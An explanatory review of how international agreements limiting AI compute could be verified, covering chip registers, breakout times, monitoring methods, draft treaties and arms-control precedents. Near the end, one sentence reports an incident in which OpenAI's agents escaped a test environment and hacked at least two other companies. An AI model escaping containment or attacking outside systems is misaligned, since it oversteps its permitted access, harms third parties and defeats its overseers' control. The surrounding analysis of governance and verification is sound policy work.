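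Even if proofs were easier to produce, they would not show everything a state's chips were doing. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which aims to prove what commercial AI services run while hiding even the structure of the model, states that its proof shows that the operator has a valid calculation, but not which chip performed it. State A could prove that every reply to every customer came from an approved model while using other chips to train a new one. Verification therefore has to combine these proofs with a method that accounts for all the chips' activity, such as taps on every cable.

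### Bounds on the size of each computation

The previous checks mostly test whether State A ran the model it said it ran. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) describes an approach that doesn't require State B to know what the program was. Reuter and colleagues call a data centre's work *compartmentalised* if it divides into many separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that training a frontier model cannot have it.

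A very long inference request of a million tokens takes up about two megabytes, and anyone with the model can reproduce the reply from that text with a modest amount of computation. Training on a trillion tokens, a small amount by current standards, takes a million times as much text. A developer could divide the training into small steps, but each step requires the current state of the model from the step before. For a trillion-weight model, that state takes up 10 to 20 terabytes, five to ten million times the size of the long request. An inspector could set the permitted input size hundreds of times above what inference needs, to avoid false alarms, and training would still far exceed it.

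Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their tests during a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to pass them. This strong claim deserves determined attempts to disprove it. If it holds up, State B could rule out frontier training without anyone having to classify State A's code. The method would suit an inference-only rule or a ban on very large runs. It would be less useful for enforcing a low ceiling on training, because the gap between inference and training narrows as the model and its training data shrink. The method also cannot show whether an inference job served a customer or a research project.

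### Tests on real hardware

Most of these figures come from calculations and small demonstrations, but two companies have begun to build larger systems. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. The pilot is the closest anyone has come so far to a working version of the audit that followed the customer's contract, but the firm has not reported any results.

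The other project puts more emphasis on testing the system against attacks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes equipment on two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that will keep using them for its own work. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded, and to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. The institute will plan its own attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The project is due to last 18 months.

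Above all, the field lacks independent attempts to defeat its equipment. A builder tends to test for weaknesses it has already thought of, while a hostile government could practise attacks in secret on a copy of the equipment. Lucid reports that Amodo's own review of the field rates the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and the physical protection of sites as "not on track", and says attacks on recomputation systems have not started.

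Lucid acknowledges that success would not produce a system ready for a treaty. A frontier cluster has far more than sixteen chips, and nobody has worked out how to extend the method to 100,000. The hardest part may be confirming that workers have correctly installed thousands of monitoring devices, which is closer to a construction problem than a computing one.

### How close the tools are

Three long reviews from 2024 and 2025 broadly agree, and differ mainly in what they would rely on first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the most encouraging. It deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances. Existing hardware would be enough for some of these agreements, while others would need major investment to develop and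 install the equipment.

Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful about the technology, concluding that many of the ideal tools were not yet feasible. But they thought that access could often take the place of these tools. If State B's inspectors can examine the machines in State A's data centres, they have less need for a perfect cryptographic proof. This assumes a great deal of political will. Rivals may refuse such access, which is why the sealed facility exists.

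Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely separate layers, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and information from people such as whistleblowers. A cheater would have to get past all of them. They caution that some of the technology does not exist yet and that other parts have not faced serious attack. They also consider outside signals only coarse supporting evidence that chips are being used for training. Gargiulo and Kulp later reached 97% accuracy, which is encouraging, but in a fleet of 200,000 honest chips, a 3% error rate would put 6,000 under suspicion at any moment.

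Estimates of how long the remaining work will take are rough. Lucid hopes to bring several key parts from "not started" or "not on track" to a tested system within its 18 months. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one to two years for the technology in *AI 2040* therefore looks optimistic for a system that rival states would depend on, since after a successful test on 16 chips it would still have to be installed on millions. Bandwidth limits could come sooner, because they use ordinary network equipment and require no agreement on who may see a model's weights. A government in a hurry would probably start with them and accept that they can rule out only the largest training runs.

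## Why limits on use still need a count of chips

Inspectors can only check what chips are doing if they know where the chips are. Suppose State A agrees not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP and lets State B monitor its million declared chips. State B re-runs a sample of jobs and finds every record accurate. If State A also keeps 10,000 chips in an unmarked building, State B has learned nothing about what those chips are doing. Lifland argues that auditors need a full inventory as well as a record of how companies divide their computing power, and this applies to states too.

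Even if State B knew about every chip, State A could expel the inspectors and use its declared chips to finish a forbidden run before anyone could respond. How long the run would take depends mainly on how many chips State A has.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go into monitored buildings, and finding existing undeclared chips. The eight proposals they reviewed focus most on the first. They conclude that as violations came to need less computing, the search for undeclared chips would fail first, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

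Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually uses cooling towers or large chillers to remove the heat. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and few buildings of that size have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, so it looks much more ordinary from above.

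Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. They acknowledge that this number rests on a single study, in which software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues similarly give a rough estimate that agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, might find those with 1,000, and would struggle to find those with fewer than 100.

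Those estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is concealing its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place compared with sites on land.

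Sales records cover more chips than satellites do, but they are less precise about location. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. The facilities it had located held only about 3 million chips (15%).

Neither percentage shows how well a treaty's inspectors would do. The 15% is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, whereas a government could demand records from every operator. The 78% overstates how precisely the chips were traced, because Epoch AI (2026) estimates the largest owners' purchases from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and company spending. These sources can show roughly how many chips Microsoft has, but an inspector needs to know which building each chip is in.

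Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster is probably far smaller, since those chips are likely to have many different owners. But a government that had secretly collected 1% of them would have the 10,000 chips in the example.

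Smuggling shows how easily sellers can lose track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. The Chinese government may know about these chips and could declare them if it joined an agreement. But the top of the range is more than five times the bottom, and an inspector who started from American sales records would face the same uncertainty.

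To get better evidence of where chips go, US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without another country's cooperation.

### Chip registers and production tracking

Searching for hidden chips is easier if inspectors only have to do it once. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored building, inspectors need to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began. A hidden stockpile would then stop growing, and its owner could not easily replace chips that failed.

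Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each state would submit a register of every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The register would give the chips' locations, types and quantities, how they were connected and, where available, their serial numbers. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

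Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Without this rule, an operator with a million chips could report 5% of them as broken and so remove 50,000 from the count. If those chips still worked, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days.

The accounting resembles the IAEA's book inventory:

chips that should be present = opening stock + new chips + transfers in − transfers out − certified destruction

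Chips are separate items, like sealed fuel assemblies, so the count should match the register exactly. An inspector who finds 99,990 chips where the register lists 100,000 can ask for the ten missing chips by serial number. The inspector doesn't have to decide whether the gap is a measurement error, as an inspector would at a plant that processes plutonium.

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm that chips are at their registered locations. Inspections could start immediately but require access to the buildings. Locations could also be checked remotely, for instance by having a trusted server send a chip a message and time the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 km away. This could show that a chip had not left the country, but an inspector would still have to check which building it was in.

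Production is easier to track than existing chips because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring memory, processors and the later stages of assembly. Inspectors could then compare the stages and ask for an explanation if, for example, a supplier shipped enough memory for a million chips but the assembly plants delivered 900,000.

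China's own chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need access to it too. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today. It would become more feasible if violations required less computing power, but they expect it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

### How quickly a state could break out

The table gives rough breakout times for a limit on training, assuming that H100s run at 40% of peak speed and all work on the same run:

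| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

A cheater with a million chips would likely need more time than the table shows. A state's chips are usually spread over many sites, and chips in different cities can't easily train one model at full speed. Engineers would also need time to prepare the run and fix faults. But even if State A took ten times as long as listed, its million chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in a month.

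Periodic inspections would probably miss a three-day run. If inspectors came every 30 days and the run started at a random time, it would have a 90% chance of finishing between visits. If State A knew the schedule, it could schedule the run between visits. The same run would take 290 days on the 10,000 hidden chips. Inspectors would make nine or ten visits in that time, but none to the building where those chips are hidden.

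Continuous monitoring could reveal the switch from inference to training on the first day. State B would then have two days to confirm the alarm, consult its allies and respond. Better monitoring lets State B notice sooner, but it does not make the run take longer.

A state can therefore break a flow limit before periodic inspections would reveal it, unless the agreement also limits the state's stock of chips, tracks where they are, or provides a way to switch them off. A stock limit would have to be very strict to work alone. For a run of 10^26 FLOP to take at least 90 days, State A could have no more than about 32,000 H100s, a third of the number xAI had in Memphis in 2024.

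If State B knows where the chips are, it can watch them continuously and, as a last resort, disable them. An off switch could be a gentler way to disable them, but its value depends on who controls it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down a monitored facility as a reliable final safeguard, because an operator can cut the power from a single point. That would stop a company whose government wanted to enforce the agreement. If the government itself were breaking out of the agreement, it would ignore an order to shut down, and their analysis does not cover what other states would do next.

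### The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored building. Companies could keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

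The limit of 16 is low because it has to protect the limit on training. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed and calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the threshold for the ban. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, the times are 18 days and five years.

In the monitored buildings, a training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. They would check that the code used only approved methods, and either country's inspectors could refuse. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn those chips off. The treaty allows remote switches that could disable chips if verification failed.

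The draft has no fixed ceiling on the number of monitored chips, but its council could limit how many chips the world made each year, so that no state could build up a large supply and then withdraw. This limit on the flow of new chips would be meant to control how fast the stock grew.

With a million monitored chips, a state that expelled the inspectors could pass 10^24 FLOP within an hour. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the level at which they expect danger, which leaves a margin of safety. If the danger began at 10^27 FLOP, for example, the state would need another month to reach it. The amount of warning depends on where the danger begins, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter breakout time that comes with keeping chips, and rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions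 and could escalate to disrupting a violator's AI development.

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the US lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections. They say governments could abuse the powers the agreement gave them, but they consider the current race more likely to concentrate power. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

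The chip limit is probably the weakest part of the design. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the limit alone would not be enough to stop training spread across many small sites, and recommends combining it with chip registries, memory limits and whistleblower programmes. The draft already includes versions of all three, but it relies on "reasonable efforts" to track sales of chips that are not in large groups. Scher and colleagues chose not to require a register of every such chip, and Rahman's conclusion is a good reason to reconsider that choice.

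Better training methods would also weaken the limit. If efficiency tripled each year, after three years 16 chips could do what takes 432 today, and the limit would have to fall below a single H100 to offer the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be undesirable anyway. This is one reason the draft restricts research.

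Counting chips can work for now because leading developers still use specialised chips that come from a few factories. Some critics doubt that it can work at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the argument of one critic, Mueller, that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure. That goes too far today, but the paper also says that outsiders could lose the ability to detect large training runs within a decade if methods for distributing them keep improving, so an agreement based on chips would be easier to start now than later.

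### AI 2040: Plan A

The agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would allow far more AI development than the draft treaty. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote small parts of the plan, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, with auditors from both countries at the factories. They would trace existing chips through customer records and move almost all of them into licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other country could audit.

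The rules would mainly cover specialised AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so a phone or laptop would not contain such a chip.

Companies would keep training models at the whitesites, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans and use it, under tight security, to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. A ceiling on capabilities is neither a stock limit nor a flow limit, but the auditors would still need to know where the chips were and what they were running.

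The plan estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would be about 300,000 chips, which could together perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. A secret project of that size could easily break any of the training limits in the table.

The authors worry less about a single run than about whether the secret project could overtake everyone else. They calculate that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, say this is because a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the monitored ones.

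Both estimates are uncertain. Nobody has tried to find 98.5% of the world's chips, and a government that planned to cheat could start hiding them before it signed. The estimate of a decade also depends on how much the secret project could learn from outside. If training efficiency tripled each year and the new methods leaked, then after two years 300,000 hidden chips could do what takes 2.7 million today.

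The plan therefore tries to slow improvements in algorithms and lets most progress come from adding chips. This makes sense as a defence against hidden projects, which could use a leaked algorithm but would not benefit from another chip at a whitesite. If the monitored stock grew from 20 million chips to 200 million, 300,000 hidden chips would fall from 1.5% of that stock to 0.15%.

But a state that openly abandoned the agreement would also be more dangerous if it had more chips. By the same rough arithmetic as in the table, a run of 10^28 FLOP would take about two weeks on 20 million chips and a day and a half on 200 million. Gan's model of two countries that keep adding computing power during a pause shows the same effect.

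In the discussion of AI Futures Project's launch post, one person who had worked on the plan preferred the opposite approach. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips, which would slow the improvement of algorithms. This person thought the approach could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. A large monitored stock makes a secret project less competitive, but a small one gives more warning if a government withdraws, so the choice depends on which danger governments fear more.

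The plan is also meant to be temporary. Astral Codex Ten cites New START and the Iran deal as evidence that such agreements eventually collapse, and argues that the countries should get what they want from this one within a decade or two. Hidden chips and better technology add to the time pressure. Once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, inspectors would have too many possible sites to check.

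The direct costs look modest. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first verification equipment would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The political drawbacks are greater. The plan would ban further advanced open-weight models, although one of its authors says the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. That author also accepts that the two governments could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version.

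In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements between the two governments. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree to ban it. The critic says a real agreement should leave the parties less to fight about. An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better idea, and thought even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation.

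In a later reply, the critic added that both governments would hesitate to sign because the plan would deter a breakout by letting each country destroy the other's computing power if it was willing to lose its own. This resembles nuclear deterrence, but radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country whose economy depended less on AI might even gain from destroying both sides' chips. These are serious problems for a plan in which more and more of the economy runs on AI. Pausing some of the other side's chips would be a less extreme response, but the two countries would still need to agree on when to do it.

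### Comparison with the Iran deal

The Iran deal also combined limits on activity with limits on equipment and materials:

| | Iran deal | Scher and colleagues | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | No enrichment above 3.67% | No new training above 10^24 FLOP | Shared ceiling on capabilities, which rises |
| Equipment | 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | At most 16 H100-equivalents in an unmonitored group | Nearly all AI chips in audited data centres |
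| Stock of material | 300 kg of enriched uranium | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Supply chain | Checks on ore and centrifuge parts | Tracking of chips from the factory | Joint control of new chips |
| Duration | 10 to 25 years, depending on the limit | As long as the danger lasts | A decade or two |

Tracking chip production would serve the same purpose as the checks on Iran's ore and rotor tubes, by making it harder to supply a secret site. It might work better, because every leading chip depends on a handful of factories.

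The AI agreements have much looser limits on equipment than the Iran deal. In that deal, the United States and its partners sought limits that would keep breakout time at about a year. To get a year's warning of a 10^26 FLOP run, an AI agreement would have to limit each state to about 8,000 H100s. Neither design sets a limit nearly that low, because both are meant to let people keep using AI.

Both also lack an equivalent of the limit on enriched uranium. Iran gave up 98% of its stockpile, so it would have had to repeat most of the work to make a bomb. The closest thing in AI is a finished model, which a violator can use as a starting point for further training. Governments could guard the models that companies still keep secret, but they could not take back those that people have already downloaded.

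Both AI agreements would therefore depend more on quick detection and response. Iran took about three years to reach 60% enrichment after the US withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, which gave other governments time to react. If either AI agreement collapsed, the chips would already be installed and connected when the inspectors left.

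## What continuous monitoring reveals and whether states would accept it

State A could use its million chips to break most training limits within days, so State B would want to monitor those chips continuously. State A might refuse even if it had no plan to cheat, because monitors could also learn how its companies train their models, who those companies' customers are and perhaps what its armed forces are doing.

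### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

An arms race is expensive for both sides, so both should prefer an agreement that keeps the same balance of power for less money. Yet states mostly arm without agreed limits, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

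Some argue that the access needed to verify compliance also exposes weaknesses. Inspectors who search a base for banned missiles may learn how to attack the base. They have to see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and two states may then fail to reach an agreement that would have benefited both.

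Coe and Vaynman express the first condition mathematically. Leaving out their discount for future gains, a state has reason to comply if:

[s + d(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − c

Here, s is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, G is the gain from success, and c is the cost of trying. The state loses the reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because everyone then learns about the new weapon.

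With invented values of 10 for R, 30 for G and 0.5 for c, inspectors need at least a 17% chance of detecting a secret effort that has a 10% chance of success in each period. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they need at least a 44% chance of detecting it. AI is a hard case by this measure, because a state can switch its chips to forbidden work within hours.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, without needing perfect inspections.

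Iraq is the strongest of the paper's cases. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter palaces large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed to question the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes, but that office also protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

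Coe and Vaynman also examine the 1920s and 1930s and the Cold War. They say the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the arming better-protected inspections could have prevented.

### Dual-use technology and the "dead zone"

This trade-off is much worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two scales. The first, *distinguishability*, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version to military use. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access.

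*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When they use it for almost everything, inspectors who come to check one item can learn about many others. Combining the two scales gives four groups:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
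| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". It includes anti-satellite weapons, on which three rounds of US–Soviet talks failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so both sides would have needed inspections to tell the difference. But by then satellites supported much of the American military and economy, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much.

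Nuclear plants are also hard to classify from outside, since the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. States accepted inspectors at these plants because a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, and think states may do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities. Governments would watch for the effects of each other's actions instead of trying to control who develops the technology. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done. This makes the approach poorly suited to a model that might be impossible to control.

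Their conclusion is less damaging to a cap on training than it first appears, because the study covers weapons and weapon platforms but not components such as microprocessors. A cap also wouldn't require anyone to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, because it would apply to civilian training runs too. Inspectors would have to tell large training runs from other work, which Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements suggest may be feasible. Integration is the harder problem, because the same data centres may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces.

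### Counting warheads and watching workloads

Monitoring how AI chips are used could reveal much more than counting the warheads on a missile, which gives an inspector only one number. The fleet of chips in Cankaya's example handles billions of requests a day, and anyone who could read the records would find contracts, medical questions and unpublished software.

Training records would be just as sensitive. They would show which data and methods a company had chosen and which experiments had failed, so a rival could avoid repeating the failures. Even a monitor that saw only the timing and volume of requests might notice a surge from the defence ministry before a military operation.

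A count can reveal damaging secrets too. A register of AI chips would give a rival the addresses of data centres it might want to attack. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because its military stocks had become dangerously low. Ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors exposed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". A state would have a similar reason to refuse a count if it had fewer chips than its rivals believed.

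The naval treaties of the same period avoided this problem because spies could see large warships under construction. Armies and air forces were harder to limit because governments could draft civilians and convert civilian aircraft. Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic solution for mechanised forces, banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles. This would have removed the need to tell military lorries from civilian ones, but it would also have deprived the economy of motor vehicles.

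A very low limit on the number of AI chips would involve a similar trade-off. Inspectors would have less need to examine what each chip was doing, but people would lose useful AI.

### How better analysis makes the trade-off worse

Daley argues that these problems compound in AI, so solving one can worsen another. Suppose State A lets State B record how much power State A's data centres draw. At first, State B can tell training from inference. Later it gets better software, which finds hidden training runs in the same readings but also identifies which model each company is using.

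State A then insists on less detailed readings, and State B becomes less certain that State A is complying. Opponents of the agreement in State B use this uncertainty to demand more access. The number of inspections was also a political judgement in the 1963 test-ban dispute, but neither side had to worry that software would soon extract far more information from each visit.

Stored data could make this worse. State B could keep years of power readings and analyse them again whenever its software improved. Before sharing any readings, State A would have to guess what a much better AI system might later find in them.

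Daley reasons about how much monitoring data would reveal but does not measure it. The cycle should be weaker if monitors collect very little. For example, even an excellent analyst could hardly reconstruct a long contract from its hash, though the timing of the hashes would still show when a data centre was busy.

Daley's own reference agreement, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance, includes some protection. A jointly run technical body would receive only specified records and compare them with chip inventories, and it could ask for further access if the evidence suggested a violation. The two governments would also decide beforehand which violations were significant and what consequences would follow. That might make it harder for opponents to treat every small doubt as a reason for more inspections.

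### Narrow answers agreed in advance

The INF negotiators faced a similar problem and found a way to reveal less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

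The United States later proposed closely monitoring a single production plant. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but the plan gave them enough confidence at much lower risk.

Cankaya's sealed facility applies the same idea to AI by re-running selected work and releasing only the verdict. This suits a treaty whose limits can be checked with narrow questions, such as whether a run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because a yes-or-no answer needn't expose the model. However, someone has to understand a project to decide whether it counts as capabilities research. Rival states may therefore find a ceiling on training easier to accept than a rule about how companies divide their computing power.

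Another possibility is a neutral inspectorate that sees a great deal but reports only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that both states would have to trust it to report cheating and keep out spies, and Iraq's experience with weapons inspectors is a reason to doubt that they would.

### How much certainty is enough

Panda and McKeon argue that good verification requires governments to avoid planning around the worst case. They recognise that this gets harder as the possible consequences get worse. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and people now worry about uncontrollable superintelligence or a rival reaching some crucial threshold first.

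Coe and Vaynman's work supports accepting imperfect checks. They defend the Iran deal against critics who complained that it gave inspectors no easy access to military bases. Such access might have helped the United States choose targets, so Iran might have rejected a deal that required it. Weaker monitoring could still have been enough to deter cheating.

But their formula also shows when a demand for near-certainty is reasonable. In the earlier example, if the gain from a successful violation rises from 30 to 60, the required chance of detection rises from 17% to 50%. Even a small chance of missing a secret training run could be intolerable if the run would bring lasting dominance, but one hidden run matters much less if AI progress is more gradual. Some disagreements about verification are therefore disagreements about how decisive a lead in AI would be.

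Panda and McKeon advise technical experts to prepare now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange among verification experts.

### Auditors inside AI companies

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, think governments could accept much more exposure. Their AI Frontiers article proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, which they call "Whole-Lab Inspection". The inspectors could read company records, question staff and examine equipment.

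Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, so many of the records inspectors would need exist. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and use AI agents to search the rest for possible violations. Inspectors could also check rules that they couldn't check with a power probe, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on research without supervision.

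Choussat and Khoja respond to the worry about trade secrets by arguing that inspections would add little to what rivals can already learn, because companies can't protect their secrets from a determined state. Employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems, and governments can bribe insiders or break into computers.

This argument is persuasive for some research secrets, but it understates what inspectors would gain. A spy may get part of a company's code and then lose access, while an inspector would have reliable access every day, including to customer data or military work that spies had never reached. The article also suggests that if either country refused inspections, the other could slow it down by sabotaging suppliers or corrupting training data. Inspectors would be well placed to learn how to do this, and Coe and Vaynman think this kind of danger makes states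 refuse access.

Choussat and Khoja are encouraged by the example of American and Russian inspectors, who counted warheads on each other's bases. Those inspectors had much narrower access than Choussat and Khoja propose, and the INF negotiators gave up on unrestricted inspections. The proposal still shows that states could check complicated rules with existing technology if they feared unrestrained AI more than espionage. A serious accident might make them feel that way, but narrower methods are still worth developing because they would require a smaller change of attitude.

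### What AI companies have endorsed

The AI company employees requested US support in developing pacing tools in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. Mowshowitz reproduced it on the blog thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI research could accelerate beyond human control and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

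The statement had 1,224 signatures by the next day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior figures at Google DeepMind and Meta. On the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to one count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier model development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world might have to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links his remark to an incident in which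 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies.

The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown or propose a particular limit. This made it easier for people with different views to sign, but makes the statement weak evidence about whether signatories would accept inspections. A company can support research into monitoring tools and still object to Chinese officials reading its code.

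### What governments have proposed

Britain has the most visible government plan for an international agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims. None of these is a limit on computing use, but independent checks could give governments some practice in verification.

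The United States and China have not yet committed to the plan. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of both. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable as obstacles.

No government appears to have endorsed an international limit on how much computation AI developers may use, or on what they may use it for. The closest policy is probably the US export controls on AI chips. They restrict what China can buy, but they are not an agreement, and the United States has not accepted a matching limit.

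Better technology alone would not change this. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the problem of sharing proof safely matters only once rivals are open to a deal. That openness can appear quickly. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, arms control can become possible when a change of leadership or social unrest makes a rival's future less certain.
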